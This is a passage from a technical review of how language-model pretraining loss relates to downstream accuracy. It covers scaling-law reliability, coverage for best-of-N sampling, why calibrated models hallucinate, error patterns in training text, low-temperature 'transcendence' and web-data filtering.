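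Another approach predicts scores directly from computation, without using the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score developers can expect to attain after post-training, given the amount of computation used in pretraining. The attainable score follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of computation. Models pretrained with similar amounts of computation still differ widely in reasoning and instruction following, so the curve is more useful for estimating what is possible than for predicting how a particular model will perform.

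### Equal losses, unequal models

Several experiments have looked for models with the same loss but different performance. The classic example is Liu, Xie and colleagues' *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. They pretrained models to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify features of the grammar.

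| Model | Pretraining loss in nats | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added objective meant to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Two models with the same architecture and almost the same loss differed in accuracy by about seven points on each of two tasks. A lookup table had the worst accuracy of the three despite having the best possible loss. These comparisons included a deliberately sabotaged model, which nobody would train in practice, but accuracy also varied among normally trained models with nearly equal losses. Larger ones were up to 6.9 points more accurate. Accuracy also kept improving when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

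Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to ordinary training's bias towards some of the many parameter settings that give the same predictions. The random variation between training batches pushes the model towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. The ordinary model was in a flatter region than the sabotaged one, and across their experiments models in flatter regions did better on the later tasks.

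This result is only about how easily developers can adapt a model to a new task. Two models that assign exactly the same probabilities to every text write the same things and give the same answers. The lookup table did badly because the classifier needed useful internal features, and a list of probabilities provided few. The experiment also required simple text on which models could come close to the lowest possible loss. The researchers say coming that close is not yet feasible on real, large-scale data.

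More recently, Wu and colleagues pretrained next-token models with different rewards. The models had similarly low perplexities, but some performed better than others after reinforcement learning. The correspondence that Mayilvahanan and colleagues described covers changes in size and architecture. These results don't contradict it, but they suggest that it may not hold when the training objective changes.

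### How often the fits fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often researchers can extrapolate from loss to performance. It revisited 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported a linear relationship between scores and a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) fitted a line well. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as the loss improved.

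The 39% figure is the share of tasks that allow a particular kind of extrapolation, not the share on which a lower loss helps. If a score stays flat and then jumps, a straight line fits badly, but models with lower losses still do better. Tasks with falling scores are a bigger problem for using loss as a stand-in for quality, because a developer who chose the model with the lower loss would get the one that does worse on those tasks.

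The choice of validation text could also change which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web corpora, RedPajama and C4, using the question-answering test CoQA. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code, although the models and their test scores were the same.

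They then compared ten tasks that Gadre and colleagues and a second group had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's results followed a clean trend, while the other's rose and fell. The two groups had used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, one set of results showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. Another task had to be left out because the evaluation software contained incorrect answers. Some failures to predict scores therefore come from the tests and the range of models, and are weak evidence about the loss.

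Lourie and Cho, now with other colleagues, are more optimistic in their 2026 reply, *Small-Scale Experiments*. They blame poor tuning for much of the trouble with small models. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the losses of models with up to 268 million. They found no usable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each scale, but their predictions were accurate when they tried 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, and they argue that this makes task performance even harder to forecast than loss.

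The reply assumes the correspondence between loss and capability and cites the 39% figure itself, so it does not show that task scores become predictable once the models are well tuned. The two findings are compatible. Even if models with equal losses always had equal scores on a task, the score could still jump or get worse as loss falls, so the model with the lower loss would not necessarily be better at that task.

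### The coverage principle

Benchmark accuracy usually concerns a single answer. But developers can also sample many answers and let a verifier pick a good one, and RLVR needs the model to produce some good answers that it can reward. Both depend on coverage, meaning whether good answers are probable enough to appear in a limited number of samples. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how next-token training can produce coverage.

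They study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest reward. As before, let q be the distribution of the text and p the model's distribution, but now over whole responses y to a prompt x. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that q(y|x) / p(y|x) ≥ N, when y comes from q

Cov_N is the share of the text's responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the text, so a lower value is better, despite the name. If a proof has a probability of 10% in the text and 0.01% under the model, the ratio is 1,000, so the proof counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 2,000.

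Chen and colleagues prove that, if the text contains good responses, a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed with roughly N samples. In their example, responses in the text are correct 10% of the time. If the model's coverage profile at N/10 is 1%, best-of-N sampling has an error of about 10%.

Cross-entropy, the usual technical name for the next-token loss, is related to coverage, but only loosely. Apart from the fixed entropy of the text, it is the average of ln(q/p), whereas the coverage profile counts how often that ratio is very large. A low average limits how many large values there can be:

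Cov_N ≤ D(q‖p) / ln(N/e)

The divergence D in this bound is for the whole response, so it tends to grow with length. As a rough estimate, the fitted gap of 0.157 nats per token between Chinchilla's loss and the estimated entropy adds up to 157 nats over 1,000 tokens. At that divergence, the bound would guarantee nothing without more than 10^68 samples.

Next-token training can do much better than this bound suggests. Suppose one response in 1,000 takes an unusual form. A training set of 500 responses then has a 61% chance of containing none of that form. If it contains none, the model that fits the training set best gives the form a probability of zero, which makes the model's divergence infinite. But the model misses only 0.1% of responses, so sampling works nearly all the time.

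The paper's main theorem generalises this. With high probability, the model that gives n training responses the highest likelihood satisfies

Cov_N ≲ F / ln N + C

where ≲ ignores constant factors. F and C measure how many meaningfully different models the training could have chosen from, relative to n. F counts fine differences between models, and C only counts differences so large that log-probabilities change by something like ln N. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the responses, and the first shrinks as N grows. The proof uses the heavy penalty that log loss places on omissions. Every training response that a model makes N times too rare costs it about ln N in log-likelihood compared with the true distribution, so a model with many such responses cannot be the one with the highest likelihood.

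The theorem assumes that one of the available models matches the text's distribution exactly and that training finds the best-fitting model. The researchers also analysed a more realistic training procedure on a simplified model, and found that coverage could get worse with length unless each update was rescaled by the size of its gradient. The theory gives a plausible reason why pretraining prepares a model for sampling and selection, but it doesn't provide a figure for any real model. Developers cannot measure the coverage profile directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of human text.

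Experiments on an artificial reasoning task with graphs agree with the theory. As problems got longer, the final divergence grew in proportion to their length, while coverage hardly changed. During a training run, the divergence fell steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one to sample from. A tournament that compared checkpoints using an estimate of coverage picked a better one.

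### When the model with the lower loss solves less

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each prompt has one right answer, and a model's loss is averaged over those answers. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 1% on every prompt, so its loss is 4.61 nats. Model B gives it 90% on half of the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, so its loss is 3.51 nats. A perfect checker identifies any right answer that appears.

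| Attempts per prompt | Prompts A solves | Prompts B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 55% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 82% |

With one attempt per prompt, B has the lower loss and solves far more prompts. From 77 attempts onwards, A solves more despite its higher loss. On the easier half of the prompts, B's loss is 4.5 nats lower than A's, but A already solves 63% of them with 100 attempts, so B can lead by at most 37 percentage points. On the harder half, B's loss is only 2.3 nats higher, but with 100 attempts it solves about 10% of the prompts, while A solves 63%. The coverage profile reflects A's advantage, since at N = 200 it is zero for A and one half for B.

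Real benchmarks have something like B's harder half. *Item Response Scaling Laws* notes that extra attempts quickly raise the chance of solving any one question, but a whole benchmark's score improves more slowly because a few questions are extremely hard for the model. Still, spreading out probability isn't generally better, since concentrating it worked better in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Performance depends on whether the probability goes to good answers on the prompts where the model is weak, and an average loss cannot show that.

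Model A's advantage also depends on having a checker. Without one, a random pick from A's 100 answers is right 1% of the time. The models' own probabilities would be an unreliable substitute, as Zenn and Geiping found for answers to the same question. Even a perfect correlation between models' average losses and average scores would only let developers rank the models, not identify correct answers. Researchers also needed answer keys to discover that lower losses usually go with higher scores. In a field where answers can't be checked, a developer who relies on the loss has to assume that the same relationship holds.

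## When matching human text and being correct come apart

A model that predicts human text well can repeat the mistakes in that text, as in the Canberra example. It can also produce falsehoods that appear nowhere in its training text, and in some fields it can be right more often than anyone who wrote that text. The outcome depends largely on how regular the truths and errors in the text are.

### Facts that follow no pattern

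Suppose a new obituary gives the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the training text. Nothing in the preceding words points to a particular date, so the best forecast gives each date a probability of 1 in 365. The loss on the date is then 5.90 nats, and no predictor could do better on average without more information. The forecast accurately expresses complete uncertainty, but if the model states a birthday when writing an obituary, it has to pick one date. The resulting sentence is false 364 times out of 365, yet as fluent and specific as a true one. The model could avoid the error by writing that the date is unknown, but obituaries rarely contain that phrase, so a model that matches them will rarely produce it.

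*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, for facts such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, a model that predicts well must hallucinate at a certain minimum rate even if its training text contains no errors. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is helpful, but a program that writes whole sentences using the same probabilities makes up lunches that nobody ate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can respond "I don't know".

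The minimum error rate depends on how many facts appear in the corpus exactly once. This relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items in a sample that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the corpus's only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays the corpus never gives. If questions follow the same distribution, a model that gives a birthday as often as the text does will have to guess about 20% of the time, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong.

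People often summarise Kalai and Vempala's result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised every birthday that appears once. Those birthdays matter only because they indicate how many others are missing from the data.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound by comparing generation with a problem they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a plausible statement and has to decide whether it is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can act as this classifier. If E is the set of possible errors and |E| is their number, the rule is to accept every statement to which the model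 gives a probability above 1/|E|. This is a verifier built from the model's own probabilities, much like the ones discussed earlier, and the bound connects its mistakes to the model's:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

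In the proof, the classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and this probability is part of the model's chance of generating an error. If it rejects true statements, some of the real text lies below the threshold. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the real text has there. Valid statements below the threshold can hold at most |V|/|E| of that probability in total, because each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must belong to errors.

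For the unknown birthday, the bound is almost exact. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model gives every date a slightly lower probability. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one. Half the test examples are true, so its error rate is one half. If we ignore "I don't know" as an answer, the bound implies that the model's error rate is at least 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

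Calibration usually means that stated probabilities match frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. The proof needs only a weaker version, measured by δ. This is the difference between the share of the model's probability that lies on statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. A model can have a δ of zero without having learned anything, for example by giving every possible string the same probability.

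Next-token training tends to make δ small. Suppose a model puts half of its probability on statements above the threshold, but they make up 60% of the real text. Scaling up the probabilities of those statements and scaling down the rest to compensate would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so a model that can make this adjustment has a δ of zero at a minimum of the loss. The same feature of log loss that rewards honest forecasts therefore also produces these errors.

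A model can also make errors because it is too weak for the task. A trigram model, a standard type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "She" or "He" that settles the matter is too far back. On an equal mix of the two sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues give an example from 2025, in which the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A better model can fix errors of this kind, but reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday.

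### Where the bound is weak

The 20% in the birthday example is what the bound approaches for very large samples. The precise version for arbitrary facts starts with the share of facts that appear once and subtracts δ, 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for one million. The 2024 bound was weaker for birthdays because it subtracted 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, that term alone is 0.82, so the bound guaranteed nothing. It was useful only for facts with far more false versions than true ones, such as who ate what, where and when.

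The proofs also assume that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest that error rates may be even higher in practice. But the rates could also be lower, since people may ask mostly about well-known facts, such as Einstein's birthday, which language models seldom get wrong.

The direct evidence for calibration is weaker than the mathematical argument for it. Both papers reproduce a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which applies to the facts and falsehoods a model generates freely.

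A more serious limitation is that the bound does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations, such as invented references. In one case, lawyers were fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a chatbot had made up. The details of a published article usually appear in many places, including its authors' CVs and several indexes, so few references should occur only once. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The bound also does not explain arithmetic errors, because a model can learn rules that give the right answer to new problems. These errors need another explanation, such as the model having too little capacity to store everything in its training text.

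The bound applies to models that imitate human text well, which is what pretraining aims for. Other language models need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors, but its probabilities are very different from those of human text.

### A separate argument about exams

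Kalai and colleagues also try to explain why hallucinations survive post-training, and this part of the paper doesn't depend on the bound. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring. They argue that developers who optimise for these benchmarks produce models that guess confidently when they are uncertain.

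Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90%. The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but the paper does not measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from benchmark scoring.

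The two arguments concern different signals, the next-token loss and benchmark scores. The loss rewards a forecast of 1/365 for each possible birthday, and the model states a falsehood only when it has to write a date. The benchmarks are verifiers because they check answers, but they reward a confident guess. Adding a verifier therefore won't necessarily stop a model from making things up.

### Errors that writers share

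Both bounds assume that the training text is free of errors. Real corpora contain many, and a model that matches its corpus closely will reproduce them. *TruthfulQA*, a 2022 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, measured how language models mimic human falsehoods, which they called imitative falsehoods. By 2025, Kalai and colleagues treated the problem as familiar enough to need no formal analysis. They wrote that base models may still replicate factual errors in their training data, and that post-training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Next-token prediction may therefore still favour a myth that a chatbot no longer repeats.

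But text often contradicts itself, and training might still favour the truth somewhat when truth and error are equally common. Krestnikov tested this with models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters, using problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equations and differentiation. Some corpora contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In others, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac.

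In one set of runs, each problem appeared once and half of the solutions were wrong. The table again shows the correct solution's share of the probability. A model that only copied the corpus would score 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.4% | 50.1% |

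Correct solutions had a modest advantage in all but the smallest model when the errors were random, but none when the errors followed a consistent false rule. A plausible reason is that a model can learn the correct rules from some problems and apply them to others. It can do the same with a consistent false rule, but not with random errors.

When the false rule was more common than the true one, the model usually assigned higher probability to solutions that followed the false rule. When 60% of solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model gave the correct solution the higher probability on only 27.8% of test problems. At 80%, that share fell to 9.6%.

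The results also held in a rougher test on Wikipedia, in which Krestnikov trained models on original paragraphs mixed with altered copies. When the names in the copies were replaced at random, models gave the original a higher probability about 70% of the time. When the replacements were consistent, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo, the figure was 46% to 49%.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, made a much stronger claim, that a single false rule removed the preference for truth but a second restored most of it. The smallest model preferred the correct solution to the recorded wrong one 47% of the time with one false rule, 78% with two and 88% with ten. A later revision instead measured the correct solution's share of the probability and found 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. As with the pairwise scores discussed earlier,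 extra false rules had only made each individual wrong answer less likely. The revision also stopped treating a correlation between the errors' compressibility and the model's preferences as evidence. The paper still reports the basic contrast between random errors and one consistent rule, but now offers compression only as an interpretation of it.

One series of experiments is an exception to this contrast, because the correct solution kept a small advantage over a single false rule at every model size. The advantage over random errors is also less reliable on new problems. When Krestnikov tested models on problems they had not seen, the correct solution's share was 45.5% at 86 million parameters and rose clearly above 50% only at 418 million (56.8%) and 474 million (54.9%). A share below 50% is hard to interpret, because a model that cannot do the arithmetic will also give the correct solution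 too little probability.

Another experiment, on models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, used errors that look random but that a model can predict from one digit of a number computed from the problem. The correct solution's share fell below one half. This fits the idea that predictability matters more than appearance, but Krestnikov doesn't claim to have shown that the models favoured the error, because they still gave the correct solution more probability than the particular wrong answer used in the corpus.

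These models are tiny by current standards, and the line between right and wrong is sharper in mathematics than in most subjects. Popular misconceptions probably fall between the two kinds of error, since people repeat them in similar words but apply them less strictly than a rule of algebra. The experiments give little reason to expect next-token training to remove these misconceptions.

### Errors that cancel

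In the experiment with ten false rules, the model gave the correct solution only 38.7% of the probability, but it spread the other 61.3% over ten wrong answers, or about 6% each. A program that always chose the most probable answer would usually have been right, even though the model gave more total probability to wrong answers than to the correct one.

Developers can move a model in this direction with a setting called temperature. Before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, the program divides every score by the temperature T. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

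new p(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so 70% for Canberra and 30% for Sydney become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 84% and 16%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of Canberra approaches 100%. If Sydney had the 70% instead, the same calculation would raise it to 84%, because the formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct.

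Lowering the temperature also moves the model away from the distribution of the text, so its expected loss rises from 0.611 nats to 0.677 at a temperature of 0.5.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study when a model can outperform all the experts who produced its training data. They prove that it cannot do so at a temperature of 1 if every expert is equally likely to answer each question. A perfectly trained model then averages the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. At a low temperature, the model's output works like a vote among the experts. If they make different mistakes, the most common answer can be right even when each of them is often wrong.

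The researchers tested this by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models did not receive ratings, rewards or the rules of the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players in their training data.

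Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits the theory, because weak players often play reasonable moves until they make a serious blunder, and a vote removes many of the blunders if different players blunder in different ways.

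A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its training data was less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players in that dataset chose from a narrower range of moves. The researchers propose that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a 2000-rated player who does, presumably because stronger players share more of their misunderstandings. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three datasets, and the researchers couldn't measure the variety of moves in the middle of a game, where most positions are unique.

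Lower temperatures also improved the answers of several language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on a reading-comprehension test. But Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors by voting is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A low temperature also helps little when the model doesn't know a birthday, because choosing the most probable of 365 almost equally likely dates is still a guess, although the model may now make the same guess every time. In open-ended writing, always taking the most probable token made GPT-2 repeat itself.

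### Sources with different expertise

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example of voting in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They created a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that GPT-2 could not have learned them in pretraining. They then simulated experts who each knew a random part of the network and held false beliefs about the rest. After fine-tuning on the writing of 100 such experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

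The correct answer could be the most common one without a majority, because about 20 experts gave it for each question while the other 80 spread their errors over many wrong answers. This depends on the simulation's assumption that the experts' mistakes were independent. Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote among them can't always be trusted.

A model can also benefit from people's tendency to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer write a corpus. Each is right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, so each averages 70% over an equal mix of questions. If each writes 90% of their text in their own field, then 86% of the statements in the corpus are correct. A model that matches this text exactly will also be right 86% of the time when sampled at temperature 1, without any voting.

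The earlier proof rules this out only because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer each question. For two experts a and b, let r_a and r_b be their expected scores on a question, and let g_a and g_b be the shares of the text about it that each of them writes. The shares add up to one, so the model's expected score is

g_a r_a + g_b r_b = (r_a + r_b)/2 + (g_a − g_b)(r_a − r_b)/2

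The first term is the score of a model that ignores who usually writes about the subject. The second is positive when the better expert writes more. Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can outperform both experts only if the second term is positive on average over all questions. In the example, that term adds 16 points to the average of 70%. They also simulated this case and found that a model could be highly accurate even when each expert knew only a small part of the network, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

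This advantage also depends on who writes about a subject. On subjects where confident amateurs write more than specialists do, the second term is negative, and a faithful model will be less accurate than the average of its sources.

Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model could combine facts known to different authors. One author might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital. If the model has learned how such facts fit together, it can name the capital of the person's birth country, which neither author could do. Like arithmetic, this relies on a pattern that holds beyond the examples in the text.

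### Regular truths and regular mistakes

We can extend the Canberra example to show how much the pattern of errors matters, using three imaginary corpora about the capitals of many countries. Each capital has one popular wrong alternative. In the first corpus, writers make scattered mistakes, so 70% of the statements about each capital are right. In the second, all writers make the same mistakes, so every statement about 70% of the capitals is right and every statement about the other 30% is wrong. In the third, most writers give the wrong alternative, so only 30% of the statements about each capital are right. Each corpus has a model that matches it exactly.

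| | Scattered mistakes | Identical mistakes | Mistaken majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss on the name, in nats | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Right answers at a temperature of 1 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Right answers at a temperature of 0.5 | 84% | 70% | 16% |
| Right answers as the temperature approaches zero | 100% | 70% | 0% |

Next-token prediction favours whatever is regular in the text, which matches the truth only when the truth is regular and the errors are not. If everyone gets the same 30% of names wrong in the same way, a model can predict the names people write perfectly and still be wrong about that 30%, and changing the sampling temperature makes no difference. If most people make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the model less accurate because it repeats that mistake more often.

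A developer cannot tell from the loss which of these situations they are in. The loss is lower for the corpus with identical mistakes than for the one with scattered mistakes, even though sampling at a low temperature gives far better answers when the mistakes are scattered. It is the same for the corpus where most statements are right as for the one where most are wrong. To tell a widely known fact from a widely shared mistake, someone has to check the statements against something other than how often people write them.

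## Who does the checking: authors, data curators and later training

People do much of this checking before or after pretraining. Programmers run code before they publish it, and referees read papers before a journal accepts them. Model developers discard most of the web text they collect, and after pretraining they train the model against answer keys and unit tests. Pretraining may work without a verifier only because of these other checks.

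### What authors check before they publish

A public code repository mostly contains programs that ran, and a mathematics journal mostly contains proofs that a referee accepted. Failed attempts usually stay on the author's computer. The next-token loss is computed the same way for a tested program as for any other text, so testing influences the model only through which text is available for training.

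It is hard to measure how much authors' checking helps, because there is no unchecked version of the web to compare against. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked at the related question of whether web pages mostly agree with the right answers to exam questions. They took questions from four subjects in the MMLU test and searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for documents with matching keywords. A language model then judged whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer.

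| Subject | Average number of supporting documents | Average number of refuting documents |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1, although most of the matching documents did neither. So on these subjects, a model that matches the web closely will usually be right. But the questions concern settled textbook facts, and the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, which people seldom use unless they know something about the subject. A search for popular myths could give very different results. The count also doesn't show how much of the ratio is due to editing and review and how much is due to people writing about what they know.

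### How a filter learns what good text looks like

Developers also select documents themselves. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes the standard tool, a quality classifier. Developers collect a small set of documents they consider good and train a program to tell these apart from ordinary web pages. The program scores every page by how much it resembles the good set, and the developers keep the highest-scoring fraction.

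The judgement therefore lies in choosing the good documents. *FLUX* (2026) reports that those for DCLM, a widely used open dataset, came from OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5. OpenHermes consists largely of instructions and answers written by language models, and ELI5 comes from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. FineWeb-Edu, another open dataset, selects pages for educational value. *MiniCPM4* (2025) reports that developers mostly choose the good examples by hand or with scores from a language model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another use of models as judges, which was to revise filters on documents where the filters and the judges disagreed. Much of the judgement in a modern corpus thus comes from earlier language models, which learned it from human text and ratings.

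Unlike the next-token loss, a quality classifier takes the same kind of input as a verifier. It can score any text, including new text. But it scores how closely the text resembles high-quality examples, rather than whether it is correct. A clear, instructive page that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital would probably pass, while a correct but badly spelled forum reply might not. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that this kind of filtering gives extra weight to the good documents that look least like ordinary web pages. Mohri and colleagues cite evidence that such filtering may improve benchmark scores without improving the loss on high-quality text. If so, part of its benefit comes from steering the model towards the kind of writing that scores well on benchmarks.

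### Filtered against unfiltered text

At ordinary training budgets, filtering helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models from scratch on 172 billion tokens and got significantly better results on eight common tasks with filtered text than with a random sample from the same web datasets. In *FLUX*, which used 530-million-parameter models, standard document filters removed 44.8% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score to 44.24. Cleaning individual lines as well raised it to 44.68 but left even less text.

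Mohri and colleagues asked whether this advantage holds when computation is plentiful and text is scarce. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept half of the text, and the full DCLM procedure kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times in the longer runs.

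Training on the unfiltered pool gave the worst results when compute was low. A 15-million-parameter model trained on it showed no sign of ever catching up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions. With 330 million or more parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training.

The researchers then took more web documents, shuffled the words in each one, and added them to the pool. The smallest model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than on the pool alone, even when there were several times as many shuffled words as normal ones. Mohri and colleagues suggest this is because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris".

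They explain the role of size with a simple linear model. In the linear model, the data mixes good and bad prediction tasks, the inputs reveal which task is which, and each task takes up one unit of capacity. A model with too few units can't learn every task, so learning a bad one may leave no room for a good one. With enough units, it can learn each task separately, and the bad ones do no harm. A language model can likewise learn to predict junk after junk and sensible text after sensible text. In support of this explanation, training on shuffled documents lost its advantage at the first token of a document, where the model has no context to indicate which kind of text is coming.

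This defence works only when bad text looks different from good text. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough ordinary-looking pages contain that claim. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey that states the common view, treats factual errors, bad grammar and inconsistent formatting alike as low-quality data that harms the model. A large model can probably cope with bad grammar and inconsistent formatting, but factual errors are more dangerous, particularly if they are consistent, as in Krestnikov's experiments with a single false rule.

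Mohri and colleagues measured success by the average loss on three corpora: filtered web text from C4, educational pages from FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, which consists of text that language models generated. Their results therefore still depended on developers' judgement of what counts as good text, now applied to the evaluation data instead of the training data.

Developers also cannot stop filtering yet. By extrapolating from pools of up to 10 billion tokens, the researchers predict that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would beat RefinedWeb, a standard filtered version, once training uses about 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less. Their two methods agree closely, but the 240-trillion-token version is 24,000 times larger than their largest pool. As an example of current practice, *Beam Model Technical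 Report* describes using quality classifiers on English web text, science and code but not on mathematics. It presents every filtering decision as a trade-off between quality and quantity.

Curation therefore looks more like a way to save computation than the reason pretraining works at all. We can't conclude the same about the checks people make on their own writing, because Mohri and colleagues' unfiltered pool still came from people who mostly got their facts right.

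### Letting checkable problems shape the targets

Developers also check the models. They pretrain a model, test it on benchmarks, change the data or the method, and start again. In *Learning What to Predict*, Ke and Fanti (2026) call this a coarse feedback loop, because the results come only after a whole run and no single update depends on them. Their method, value-based pretraining, uses feedback at each training step. It applies to continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing model.

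A second, much smaller model, the task designer, changes what the main model tries to predict. Normally the target gives the recorded token a probability of 1. The designer may move some of that probability to a few alternatives that the main model already finds likely:

target(a) = (1 − α)·m(a) + α·r(a)

As before, m(a) is 1 if a is the recorded token and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses α, which has an upper limit, and r, a distribution over the recorded token and the alternatives. If the recorded token is "Canberra", α is 0.2 and r gives Canberra and Sydney a probability of 0.5 each, the target becomes 90% Canberra and 10% Sydney. The main model then minimises its cross-entropy against this target.

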